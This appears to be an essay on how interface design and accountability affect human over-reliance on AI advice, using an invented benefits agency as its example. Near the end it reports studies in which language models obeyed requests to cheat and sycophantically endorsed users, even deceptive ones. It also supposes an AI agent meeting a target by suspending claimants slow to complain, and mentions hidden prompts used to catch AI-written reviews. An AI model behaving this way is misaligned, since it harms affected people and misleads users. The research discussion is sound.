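Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the task was easy, people over-relied on the AI as often with explanations as without them. When it was hard, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when they were easy to follow. People also over-relied less when they earned more money for a correct answer.

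A maze suits this theory because anyone who makes the effort can see whether a route leads out. Benefit claims are less clear-cut, but the theory still gives the designer a definite goal, which is to provide an explanation that takes less work to check than the claim itself.

The sentence about July's income fails this test. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the claimant declared the money. To find out, the caseworker has to open the payslips, add them up and compare the total with the declaration, as she did before the tool arrived. If the screen showed the declared income next to the payslip total, she could check the flag in a minute. For the seasonal worker in the invented case, the difference would be zero. The head should ask for this change first because it would save time.

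The money in the maze experiment matters too. If the operations manager rewards caseworkers for closing files, they gain little from catching a wrong flag, however good the explanation is.

### The experiment with meals

A tool can make people think about an explanation when they wouldn't do so on their own. This technique, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues tested it with AI advice in a widely cited experiment.

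The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrate three times out of four. Otherwise it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate.

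Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One version of this display added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. (Each person tried two designs in all, so the groups overlapped.)

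| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

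Forcing people to think before they accepted the AI's suggestions reduced over-reliance on the first choice from 64 to 48 per cent. Over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent if we count just the people who followed the AI on both choices, and that difference could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best without it, and forcing them to think recovered less than half of what they lost by seeing its suggestions.

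Forcing also failed to improve performance over all the meals. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, it made people reject good advice as well as bad. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, as it was for three quarters of the meals, success in finding the main source of carbohydrate fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. That loss cancelled most of the gain on the meals where the AI was wrong.

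When the AI was wrong, participants in the experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This partly supports the experiment's reputation for showing that people dislike the designs that help them, but the differences in average ratings were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance.

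Buçinca and colleagues also asked who benefited from forcing. They used a short questionnaire to measure *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of the high half who made both choices correctly from 2 to 11 per cent. In the low half, the share rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The high half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing may widen the gap between people who already do well and people who do not.

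This is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is weak. A result can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't differ. On the first choice alone, the two groups improved almost equally, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions helped people low in need for cognition rely on an AI more appropriately. The agency should therefore check whether a design helps all three of its caseworkers, but it has no reason to assume that only the studious one will benefit.

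### Three ways to hold back the answer

The results of the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, but for now an organisation has to choose between the designs by how each is supposed to work, what it requires and whether it suits the job.

Deciding first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. But deciding first takes time on every case, including those where the advice would have settled the matter at once. Someone who has committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice.

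At the invented agency, a caseworker opens only flagged files, so she already knows that the tool has marked each claim as suspicious. The designer could still hide the reason for the flag until she has listed any payments she cannot explain. The seasonal worker's payslips explain all her income, so the caseworker's list would have been empty, and the warning about unexplained income would then have looked odd. The agency could hide the flag itself only by mixing in unflagged files. Reviewing 60 of these a month, at 45 minutes each, would take 45 hours.

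Showing the answer only on request requires one click from the user. People sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, and Buçinca and colleagues expected that someone who had asked for an explanation would pay more attention to it. The design's weakness is that clicking, or not clicking, can become a habit. A caseworker who learns to click the button as soon as she opens a file is effectively using the ordinary display, and one who never clicks it gets none of the tool's information.

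If a delay works, it does so because people form their own opinion while they wait and then compare it with the advice, though nothing makes them do this. Participants in the experiment could look at the photograph during the 30 seconds, and a designer should similarly leave the file open. If the caseworker can only watch a progress bar, the agency pays for the time without any benefit. Participants also saw a false message that the AI was processing the image. An agency that wants its staff to question the software's advice should instead be honest with them about the pause.

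### Partial explanations

A tool can also explain only part of its answer, in the hope that working out the rest makes the user think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections varied in length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

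Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, so withholding part of the explanation apparently did not help.

This fits the theory that people check an explanation when checking takes little effort. Anyone who can see a proposed path and the length of each connection can check the path by adding up the lengths. In tasks like these, leaving something out makes checking harder. A partial explanation might still do better where the full one is long or hard to follow. But the agency should not hide the payslip total in the hope that caseworkers will work it out themselves, because many won't.

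### Questions about the AI's assumptions

Many AI tools now produce a plan before they carry out a task. This gives users a chance to spot a misunderstanding before it spoils the result, but they may accept the plan as readily as they accept the tool's other output.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, by choosing from a list or writing their own. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and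 a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

In a separate set of interviews, one person skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. The question about assumptions worked as intended by leading them back to a step that relied on information missing from the source material.

In the experiment, people who answered questions about assumptions over-relied on the AI least and people who answered "what if" questions over-relied on it most, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions and just had a "Proceed" button. The abstract's claim that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore easy to misread. The experiment gives some reason to prefer them to "what if" questions, but it does not show that they work better than asking no questions.

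Another problem is that Ghosh and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between tasks and between participants, contradicts their unadjusted results. In the model, the odds that someone would judge the AI's work accurately were less than half as high with questions about assumptions as with no questions (an odds ratio of 0.45). They describe the order of the groups as consistent with the unadjusted results, but it is the reverse. People are also more accurate on tasks with errors in the model, but less accurate on them in the unadjusted figures. Both contradictions would disappear if somebody had accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers. That is only a guess, and until somebody checks the data, the study is weak evidence for either kind of question.

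The abstract's claim that users nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful is also doubtful. The ratings of the two kinds of question did not differ significantly, and of the 12 people interviewed, six preferred the questions about assumptions and four preferred "what if". People who had to answer both kinds gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but they did not over-rely significantly less than the other participants. A designer would learn little about which questions work by asking users which ones they liked.

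The agency could easily try asking caseworkers about the assumptions behind a flag, because the tool's flags rest on the same few assumptions. One question might be "This flag is correct only if the July income was not declared. Which document shows that?" The designer could write the question once, and the caseworker could answer it in about a minute.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

All the designs so far keep the AI's recommendation and try to make people think about it. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a more thorough change, *evaluative AI*, in which the software need not recommend anything. It can help rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user chooses which hypotheses to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each.

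*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which the system gives an answer and then justifies it. The caseworker in the invented agency sees a warning and a reason for it. Under Miller's approach, she might see two hypotheses, "undeclared income" and "declared seasonal income", each with the facts for and against it. The payslips would appear at the top of the screen as evidence against the first.

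The software needs some way to decide how strongly a fact counts. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) builds on a framework called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight of a piece of evidence E for a hypothesis H is

log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)],

the logarithm of how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

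Of the agency's 10,000 claims, 400 are irregular, so the odds that a claim is irregular start at 1 to 24. Suppose a sudden jump in income appears in 60 per cent of irregular claims and 5 per cent of the others. The jump is then 12 times as likely in an irregular claim, so it raises the odds to 1 to 2. Suppose also that payslips match the declaration in 2 per cent of irregular claims and 90 per cent of the others. A match is then 45 times as likely in a claim that is in order, so it lowers the odds to 1 to 90. (This assumes that the two facts are independent among irregular claims and among claims in order.) If the tool reported only the jump, the caseworker would think the claim had a one in three chance of being irregular, when both facts together make the chance about one in ninety.

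In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* compared this approach with giving people a recommendation and an explanation, and with giving them an explanation but no recommendation, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. People who received evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately and over-relied less than people who received recommendations, but they were slightly more likely to reject correct advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a comparison of the same three approaches in which the better decisions took no longer.

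This is more encouraging than most of the evidence on cognitive forcing because decisions improved overall, but it comes from few experiments. It is also slightly worrying that participants who saw evidence for and against paid more attention to that evidence and less to their own background knowledge. That is good if the evidence is complete. But if the designer never thought of seasonal work, the software will not list it as a hypothesis, and a caseworker who knows that the local farms hire in June may be less likely to think of it herself. The screen should therefore let her add her own hypothesis.

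The agency also cannot fully remove the recommendation as long as it sends caseworkers only the flagged claims, but it can word the flag less like a verdict, for example by replacing "unexplained income" with "income changed in July".

### A machine that questions the user

Software can also prompt users to examine their own judgement rather than the AI's answer. Such software is called a *reflection machine*. Suppose a caseworker has decided to suspend a payment that an AI tool flagged. The software might prompt her to state which fact in the file she relied on most, what she would expect to find if the claimant were telling the truth, and whether she has looked for it. It can do this without having the right answer, so it can be useful even when the AI tool is wrong.

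Reflection machines are similar to ExtendAI, a system that Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI help me think but for myself*. Participants made investment decisions. ExtendAI built on the reasons they gave for their own choices, while a second AI only made recommendations. ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending AI took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. It seems that a machine that starts from the user's reasoning can help her improve it but is less likely to tell her something new.

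A chatbot that only asks questions comes closer still. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one with ChatGPT, one alone and six with chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use. One of these, Elenchus, gave no answers and replied with questions that challenged the user's premises.

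| | ChatGPT | Elenchus | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the text was their own (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Share of the text they could recall later | 38% | 78% | 88% |

Elenchus did much better than ChatGPT. But when people wrote without any AI, they felt more ownership of the text, remembered more of it and, on average, finished sooner. If the aim is just to keep people thinking, taking the software away may work as well as having it ask questions. Some participants said the questions gave them useful directions for their thinking. Another, who already knew what to argue and needed supporting information, found them merely frustrating.

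None of this shows that a reflection machine would improve decisions about benefits. Chen and Gero measured involvement, using paragraphs that could not be judged right or wrong. A fluent question can also mislead. "Have you considered that she may be hiding other income?" would make a caseworker think about the wrong thing. The agency should test the questions on old claims as carefully as it tests the flags.

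### How people react

Chen and Gero's other chatbots suggest which kinds of friction people will tolerate. One required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt. Another made users draft their own answer before it replied. A third blurred its response unless users held down four keys at once, and a fourth showed its response for 15 seconds at a time. The fifth limited every reply to one sentence.

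All six designs, including Elenchus, increased people's workload, their sense of ownership and the time they took. The average task took 3.15 minutes with ChatGPT. Elenchus added 2.96 minutes, and the 20-word minimum added 3.41. The 20-word minimum and the 15-second limit caused the most extra frustration, and drafting an answer first caused the least. One participant complained of having to write 100 words to get 50 back.

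Some participants got around the length requirement. One added long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. The designers had included a check for repeated sentences to prevent padding, but it was evidently not enough.

Effort spent operating the interface does not help anyone think about the case. Participants who kept losing sight of the chatbot's answer became occupied with getting it back. In *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation*, Koch, Liao and Casiez (2026) distinguish a pause that invites people to state their reasons from an obstacle that merely slows them down. A designer can apply this distinction by asking how someone would get through a step fastest. If a caseworker can get past a compulsory comment box by typing "checked", she will soon do so 200 times a month. Requiring her to select the payslip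 that conflicts with the declaration would make looking at the payslips the fastest way through.

In Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may accept friction that would make ordinary consumers give up on a product. That may be true of doctors who see the point of it. But a caseworker cannot switch to another product, so her employer may mistake her lack of choice for acceptance. The employer should watch for identical comments and answers given within two seconds.

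### Where to spend the minutes

Each step looks cheap on a single file, but the invented agency has 600 flags a month.

| Step | Extra time per flag | Extra time for 600 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Click to see the reason | 5 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Wait | 30 seconds | 5 hours |
| Answer a question about an assumption | 1 minute | 10 hours |
| Write down a first answer | 2 minutes | 20 hours |
| Answer a reflection machine | 3 minutes | 30 hours |

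The wait is as long as the one in the experiment with meals, and the time for the reflection machine is close to what Elenchus added. The other times are guesses. At 45 minutes a file, the wait takes as much time in total as reading almost seven files, and the reflection machine takes as much as reading 40. The caseworkers already have too few hours for 600 flags, so they would have to spend less time reading files or ringing claimants. A phone call is more likely than a question on a screen to reveal that someone picks fruit every summer, so a step that displaces calls probably does harm.

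The agency therefore has to choose where to use friction. A step is worth adding if

e × g × H > (1 − e) × r × M + t.

Here e is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, g is the extra share of wrong outputs that the step leads people to reject, and H is the harm of accepting a wrong output. Similarly, r is the extra share of correct outputs that the step leads people to reject, M is the harm of rejecting a correct output, and t is the value of the time the step takes. H, M and t must be in the same unit, such as money.

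The value of adding friction depends heavily on the tool's error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that friction had the same effect on caseworkers as on the people choosing ingredients, so that g is 0.19 and r is 0.05. Since 320 of the agency's 600 flags are wrong, caseworkers would clear about 61 more wrong flags and mistakenly release about 14 more irregular claims. If only 30 of the 600 flags were wrong, they would clear about six more wrong flags and mistakenly release about 29 more irregular claims. Adding friction would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension did about five times as much harm as a mistaken release, even before counting the time it takes.

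H and M depend on the stakes and the chance of reversing a mistake. A claimant may lose her home after a wrongful suspension, and repaying her six weeks later does not undo that. If the agency can restore the money the same afternoon, H is much smaller. A mistaken release is often easier to correct because the agency can review the claim the next month and recover the money, though not always if the claimant has already spent it. An unnecessary letter asking for payslips does little harm. So the agency should add friction before a suspension and let caseworkers clear claims and request documents without it.

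This arrangement makes clearing a claim the easier choice, the reverse of the bias that Sterz and colleagues warned about. The agency may want that, given the harm a suspension can do. But it should count the irregular claims that caseworkers release, to measure the arrangement's downside.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, predicted partly from how uncertain the AI is. But the agency's tool may give seasonal workers high scores with great confidence because of its training data, so this method could miss those cases. It would be simpler for the software to ask its questions only when the caseworker is about to suspend a payment without having opened the payslips.

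If that happened with 150 of the 600 flags, three minutes of questions each time would take seven and a half hours a month, which is the time needed to handle ten files. If correcting a wrongful suspension takes staff 90 minutes, the agency would recover that time by preventing five of them, and five claimants would also be able to pay their rent.

The head can test whether this is realistic in her pilot. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that the effect of just making people stop and think is a useful baseline for judging more complicated designs. The head could divide the pilot's old claims into comparable sets and try the ordinary screen, a 30-second pause, and a screen showing evidence for and against each hypothesis, measuring both the caseworkers' time and their mistakes. If the evidence screen does no better than the pause, she should choose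 the pause. If neither does better than the ordinary screen, she would do more good by using the hours for phone calls.

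## Getting people to justify and own their decisions

A caseworker may take more care over a decision if she expects a colleague to ask how she reached it than if she only has to answer a question on a screen and knows nobody will read her answer. Accountability can influence a decision before anyone makes it. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017), a journalist at The Atlantic, that most forms of it do not improve judgement.

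### Errors in a flight simulator

Some of the best evidence on accountability and automated advice comes from an experiment with a simple flight simulator, which Skitka describes in *Automation*. In it, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that told them when to press a button. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

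The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events that required a response. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 among students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed 3.9 of these instructions on average, though the gauges or the map contradicted them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces such errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds than students who answered to nobody. Answering for how fast they responded or how closely they followed the target did not help in the same way. People apparently put their effort into whatever they expect to be questioned about. A manager at the invented benefits agency who asks caseworkers only how many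 files they have closed is therefore holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, and the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Still, managers evidently cannot ensure that people feel accountable just by telling them they are.

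It is also unclear whether the person asking the questions has to be nearby. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and no researcher in the room. He told half that an interview would follow and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, including the players' scores, but not on how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This is weak support for accountability at a distance, which most offices would have to rely on.

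### Who asks, and when

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research and identifies when accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience. They should not know what the audience thinks, but they should expect it to care about accuracy and how they reached their conclusion. It also helps if the audience is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation.

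These conditions rule out two easy ways of handling an awkward question. Someone who knows what her audience wants to hear can simply say it, which is much easier than weighing the evidence. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability sometimes led managers to emphasise whatever information was acceptable to the people they answered to. And someone who learns only after a decision that she must explain it can defend what she has already done. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountability made people more defensive and more willing to continue with a failing course of action.

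Suppose everyone at the invented agency knows that the operations manager hates overpayments. A caseworker who has to justify her decisions to the manager can protect herself by suspending payments whenever she is in doubt. If the manager asks for reasons only when a claimant complains, the caseworker will look for any fact that supports the suspension, such as a jump in July income.

Wilkins notes that the opinions of real audiences, such as managers and voters, are seldom unknown, and an agency can't change that for its managers. But it could ask an experienced caseworker from another office to question its caseworkers. She might pick 24 decisions a month at random from the 600 flagged claims and spend 15 minutes on each, asking the caseworker who made it what they looked at and what would have changed their mind. This would take six hours of the caseworkers' time, as much as handling eight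 files. Each decision would have a 4 per cent chance of being picked, and nobody could tell in advance which ones to be careful about.

The sample should include claims that caseworkers cleared as well as payments they suspended, so that neither decision becomes the safer one to make.

Tone matters too. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or curiosity into an accusation. People react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. The colleague from the other office would do better to ask a caseworker for help understanding a decision than to ask for a defense of it.

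### Judging the reasoning or the result

An organisation can judge people on how they decide (process accountability) or on how their decisions turn out (outcome accountability). Process accountability fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better, and it does better in most laboratory experiments. Patil and colleagues list studies in which people who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to persist with a bad investment. One proposed reason is that people who answer for results feel more stress but get no guidance on how to do better.

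In the flight simulator, the way to be accurate was to check the gauges, so a student who worried about results and one who worried about method would have done much the same thing. That would explain why answering for accuracy worked there, which may seem to be an exception. The two kinds of accountability produce different behavior when a good method often leads to a bad result.

Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory findings carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, people who had to explain their process did not know what the researchers considered a good one, so they had to find reasons that anyone would accept. Organisations usually tell staff what the proper process is, and staff can follow it without thinking. A caseworker at the invented agency can tick the required boxes for "file read" and "income checked" and still miss the payslips.

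Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two over a much longer period. More than a thousand people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They had up to 137 questions and could revise their answers as the news changed. The researchers judged some forecasters on how well they followed a set of forecasting guidelines, some on accuracy and some on both. Others were not held accountable.

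Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on process, and the gap grew over time. But those judged on process were better at sharing what they knew, and reading what they shared made other people more accurate. Judging people on both accuracy and process led to more accurate forecasts than judging them on process alone, and more useful sharing than judging them on accuracy alone. Chang and colleagues admit that someone could always blame a poor result for process accountability on the guidelines used in the study.

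Every question the forecasters faced eventually had a known answer, which caseworkers usually lack. A caseworker who suspends a payment may never hear what happened next. The agency would have to tell her, ideally every month, which of her suspensions were wrong and which of the claims she cleared were irregular.

A caseworker's employer should be slow to judge her on one month's figures. Suppose she handles 200 claims a month and, in the long run, decides 90 per cent of them correctly. She will make 20 mistakes in an average month, but chance alone could easily bring that to 16 or 24. A colleague who makes eight fewer mistakes this month may be no better at the job.

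Results are also easy to manipulate. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the food company Heinz, which paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose every year. The managers therefore adjusted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that pressure may change which mistakes people make without making anyone better at telling good cases from bad. If the invented agency blamed its caseworkers only for releasing irregular claims, they could avoid all blame by suspending every flagged claim.

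The agency would probably do best to question caseworkers about their reasoning and share their results with them as information. If results remain poor over several months while the reasoning sounds excellent, the agency should suspect the process.

### When pressure makes people worse

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 24 reviews, first alone and then after seeing an AI's opinion, which was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. For a third of the reviews, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and for another third, people got the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. Depending on the group, the AI gave no explanation, highlighted the words it relied on, or came with an explanation written by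 ChatGPT.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first accepted correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted wrong advice. The threat of losing money had mixed effects. Among people who saw the written explanations, for example, it reduced acceptance of correct advice by 5 per cent and resistance to wrong advice by 8 per cent. The time limit was more harmful, and significantly reduced both among people who saw the written explanations. People took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and about 30 without it, so they rushed even though their usual pace was almost fast enough.

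They also summarise a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which pressure from responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led managers to make worse use of AI advice. This more directly challenges the idea that responsibility makes people careful, but the managers only reported what they would do.

No experiment has compared all these kinds of pressure on the same task, so any explanation of the difference is partly a guess. The most plausible one is that pressure helps when people can do something useful with the extra effort. In the flight simulator, people could check whether the aid was right by looking at the gauges. They had no comparable way to check the hotel reviews. People tell real reviews from fake ones only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and ChatGPT could write an equally plausible explanation for either answer, so the fear of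 losing 80 cents could only make people worry more.

The kind of pressure differed too. A fine for a wrong answer is a form of outcome accountability, but the participants didn't have to explain their reasons to anyone. After two practice reviews, nobody told them whether they were right, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. A time limit is even less like accountability, because it takes away time for checking.

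Having to explain their decisions should help caseworkers, as long as they have the time, because they can check a flag against payslips and call the claimant. Combining a bonus for correct decisions with a target for closed files would create conditions closer to those of the hotel reviews.

### How tools loosen the sense of responsibility

Accountability works partly by making people feel that a decision is theirs, and AI tools can weaken that feeling. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who had only one action available felt less responsible for a crash. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a similar lack of control in offices, where staff usually have no say in whether a tool is introduced. But they remain responsible for decisions made with it and have to make them faster. Some respond by avoiding the tool as far as they can, others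 by accepting its suggestions without question.

People who give instructions to a machine can also distance themselves from what it does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

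When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When others delegated the reporting to a machine and had to give it explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a three, about 75 per cent were honest. When they could instead set a goal somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, only 12 to 16 per cent were.

A person who writes "report six when the die shows three" has plainly ordered a lie, while one who chooses profit as the goal gets the same result but can tell herself she never asked for it. The interface may explain some of the gap, since people could have thought the researchers were happy for them to use a profit setting. Lying about dice for small sums is also very different from running a public office. But the gap is large enough that an organisation should take some notice of it.

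At the invented agency, the manager might tell an AI agent to "reduce overpayments by 10 per cent". The agent could do this by suspending people who are slow to complain, without her having to consider whether that was acceptable. If she had to write a rule instead, such as "propose a suspension when a payslip shows more income than the claimant declared", she would have to decide what she was willing to take responsibility for.

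In another part of the research, Köbis and colleagues had people ask either a human or a language model to cheat for them. The models were far more likely than the humans to obey requests for outright cheating. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating made the models obey less often, but usually did not stop them entirely. Organisations have always depended to some extent on subordinates who refuse improper instructions, and they lose some of that protection when they hand the work to software.

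A chatbot can also reassure someone who ought to have doubts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from 11 AI models with responses from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either an agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one.

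People who used the agreeable AI were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, so a company that designs its chatbot to please users has little reason to make it less agreeable.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do about personal quarrels, which may differ from what officials do about complaints. But suppose the seasonal worker complains, and the caseworker asks a chatbot whether the suspension was reasonable. She will describe the case as she saw it, including the jump in income but not the payslips, which she never opened. An answer that agrees with her would make her less likely to reopen the file, which is all she needs to do to correct the mistake.

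### Judgements that somebody has to own

An organisation cannot ask its staff to defend every sentence they write, so it has to choose which judgements matter. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) calls these choices *judgment ownership checkpoints*. At each one, a named person, who may have used AI, must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the conclusion, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting a mistake. Ye calls a judgement "unowned" if AI has shaped it and nobody is prepared to answer for it.

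Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. A reviewer who writes her own assessment and has an AI tidy the English still owns her judgement. But if a reviewer submits objections that an AI produced and that he could not defend if the paper's author replied, no one owns the judgement.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to control this in 2026 with two sets of rules. The strict set banned reviewers from using language models at all. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their wording, with limits on delegating the assessment itself. According to Ye, the organisers looked for violations of the strict rules with hidden prompts that a human reader would not notice but a language model might follow. They then rejected hundreds of submissions connected with reviews that appeared to break those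 rules.

A conference is entitled to enforce its rules, and authors can reasonably resent a review that no person wrote. But Ye points out that detecting AI use does not reveal which parts of a review the reviewer delegated or whether they could defend those parts. The strict rule would also permit a careless review written by hand. If ICML wanted reviewers to own their judgements, it could have asked a sample of them a follow-up question about the paper's main weakness. That would take more work than hidden prompts, and it might be impractical with thousands of reviewers.

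Courts have found it easier to penalise people directly for not taking ownership of their work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline injury case, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the other side could not find the decisions, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce them, and they filed text that ChatGPT had also invented. He fined them and their firm 5,000 dollars. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Courts have since penalised other lawyers for similar filings.

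The *Mata* lawyers failed almost every part of Ye's test. They had not read the cases they cited, so they could not explain why those cases supported their argument, and they kept defending the citations when they should have withdrawn them. This was fairly easy to establish because a case either exists or doesn't. It is harder to tell whether a caseworker has really judged a claim, since a fluent speaker or chatbot can produce an explanation afterwards.

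Ye's proposal is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that such checkpoints improve decisions. They fit the experiments fairly well, because people know beforehand which judgements they will have to explain. At the invented agency, the caseworker should own the judgements that the claimant has undeclared income and that suspending the payment now is better than asking for another document. The operations manager should own the judgement that finding 280 irregular claims justifies 320 wrong flags a month. Minor choices, such as the layout of the letter, don't need an owner.

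### Why people hide their use of AI

People can discuss how a tool shaped a judgement only if they are willing to say they used it. Ye describes research by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit. They seldom mentioned it to colleagues, because it could make them look lazy or less professional. Journalists could see each other's finished articles but didn't know how they had been written. The newsrooms therefore had little chance to agree on which uses were harmless and which handed an editor's judgement to the AI.

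Some simple arithmetic shows why penalties for disclosure backfire. Let d be what someone loses by admitting that she used AI, c what she loses if her employer catches her hiding it, and q the chance of being caught. If she cares only about these costs, she will hide it whenever

d > q × c.

If the employer punishes an honest admission as severely as a discovered secret, d equals c, and hiding always carries the lower expected penalty because q is less than one. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty for discovered concealment must be more than ten times the penalty for admission before honesty becomes the better choice. An employer can raise c or q, as ICML did, but harsher penalties do not make AI text easier to detect, and more detection means more surveillance, so reducing d is usually easier.

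Suppose a caseworker uses a chatbot to summarise long files. If she would be reprimanded for admitting it, she will keep quiet, and her agency won't discover that the summaries leave out payslips. Her colleagues may be doing the same thing. The agency would learn more if it asked staff what the AI did in each case, such as improving the wording, summarising the file or suggesting the decision, and didn't penalise them for their answers. It should criticise only false reasons for a decision, whether a person or the AI wrote them.

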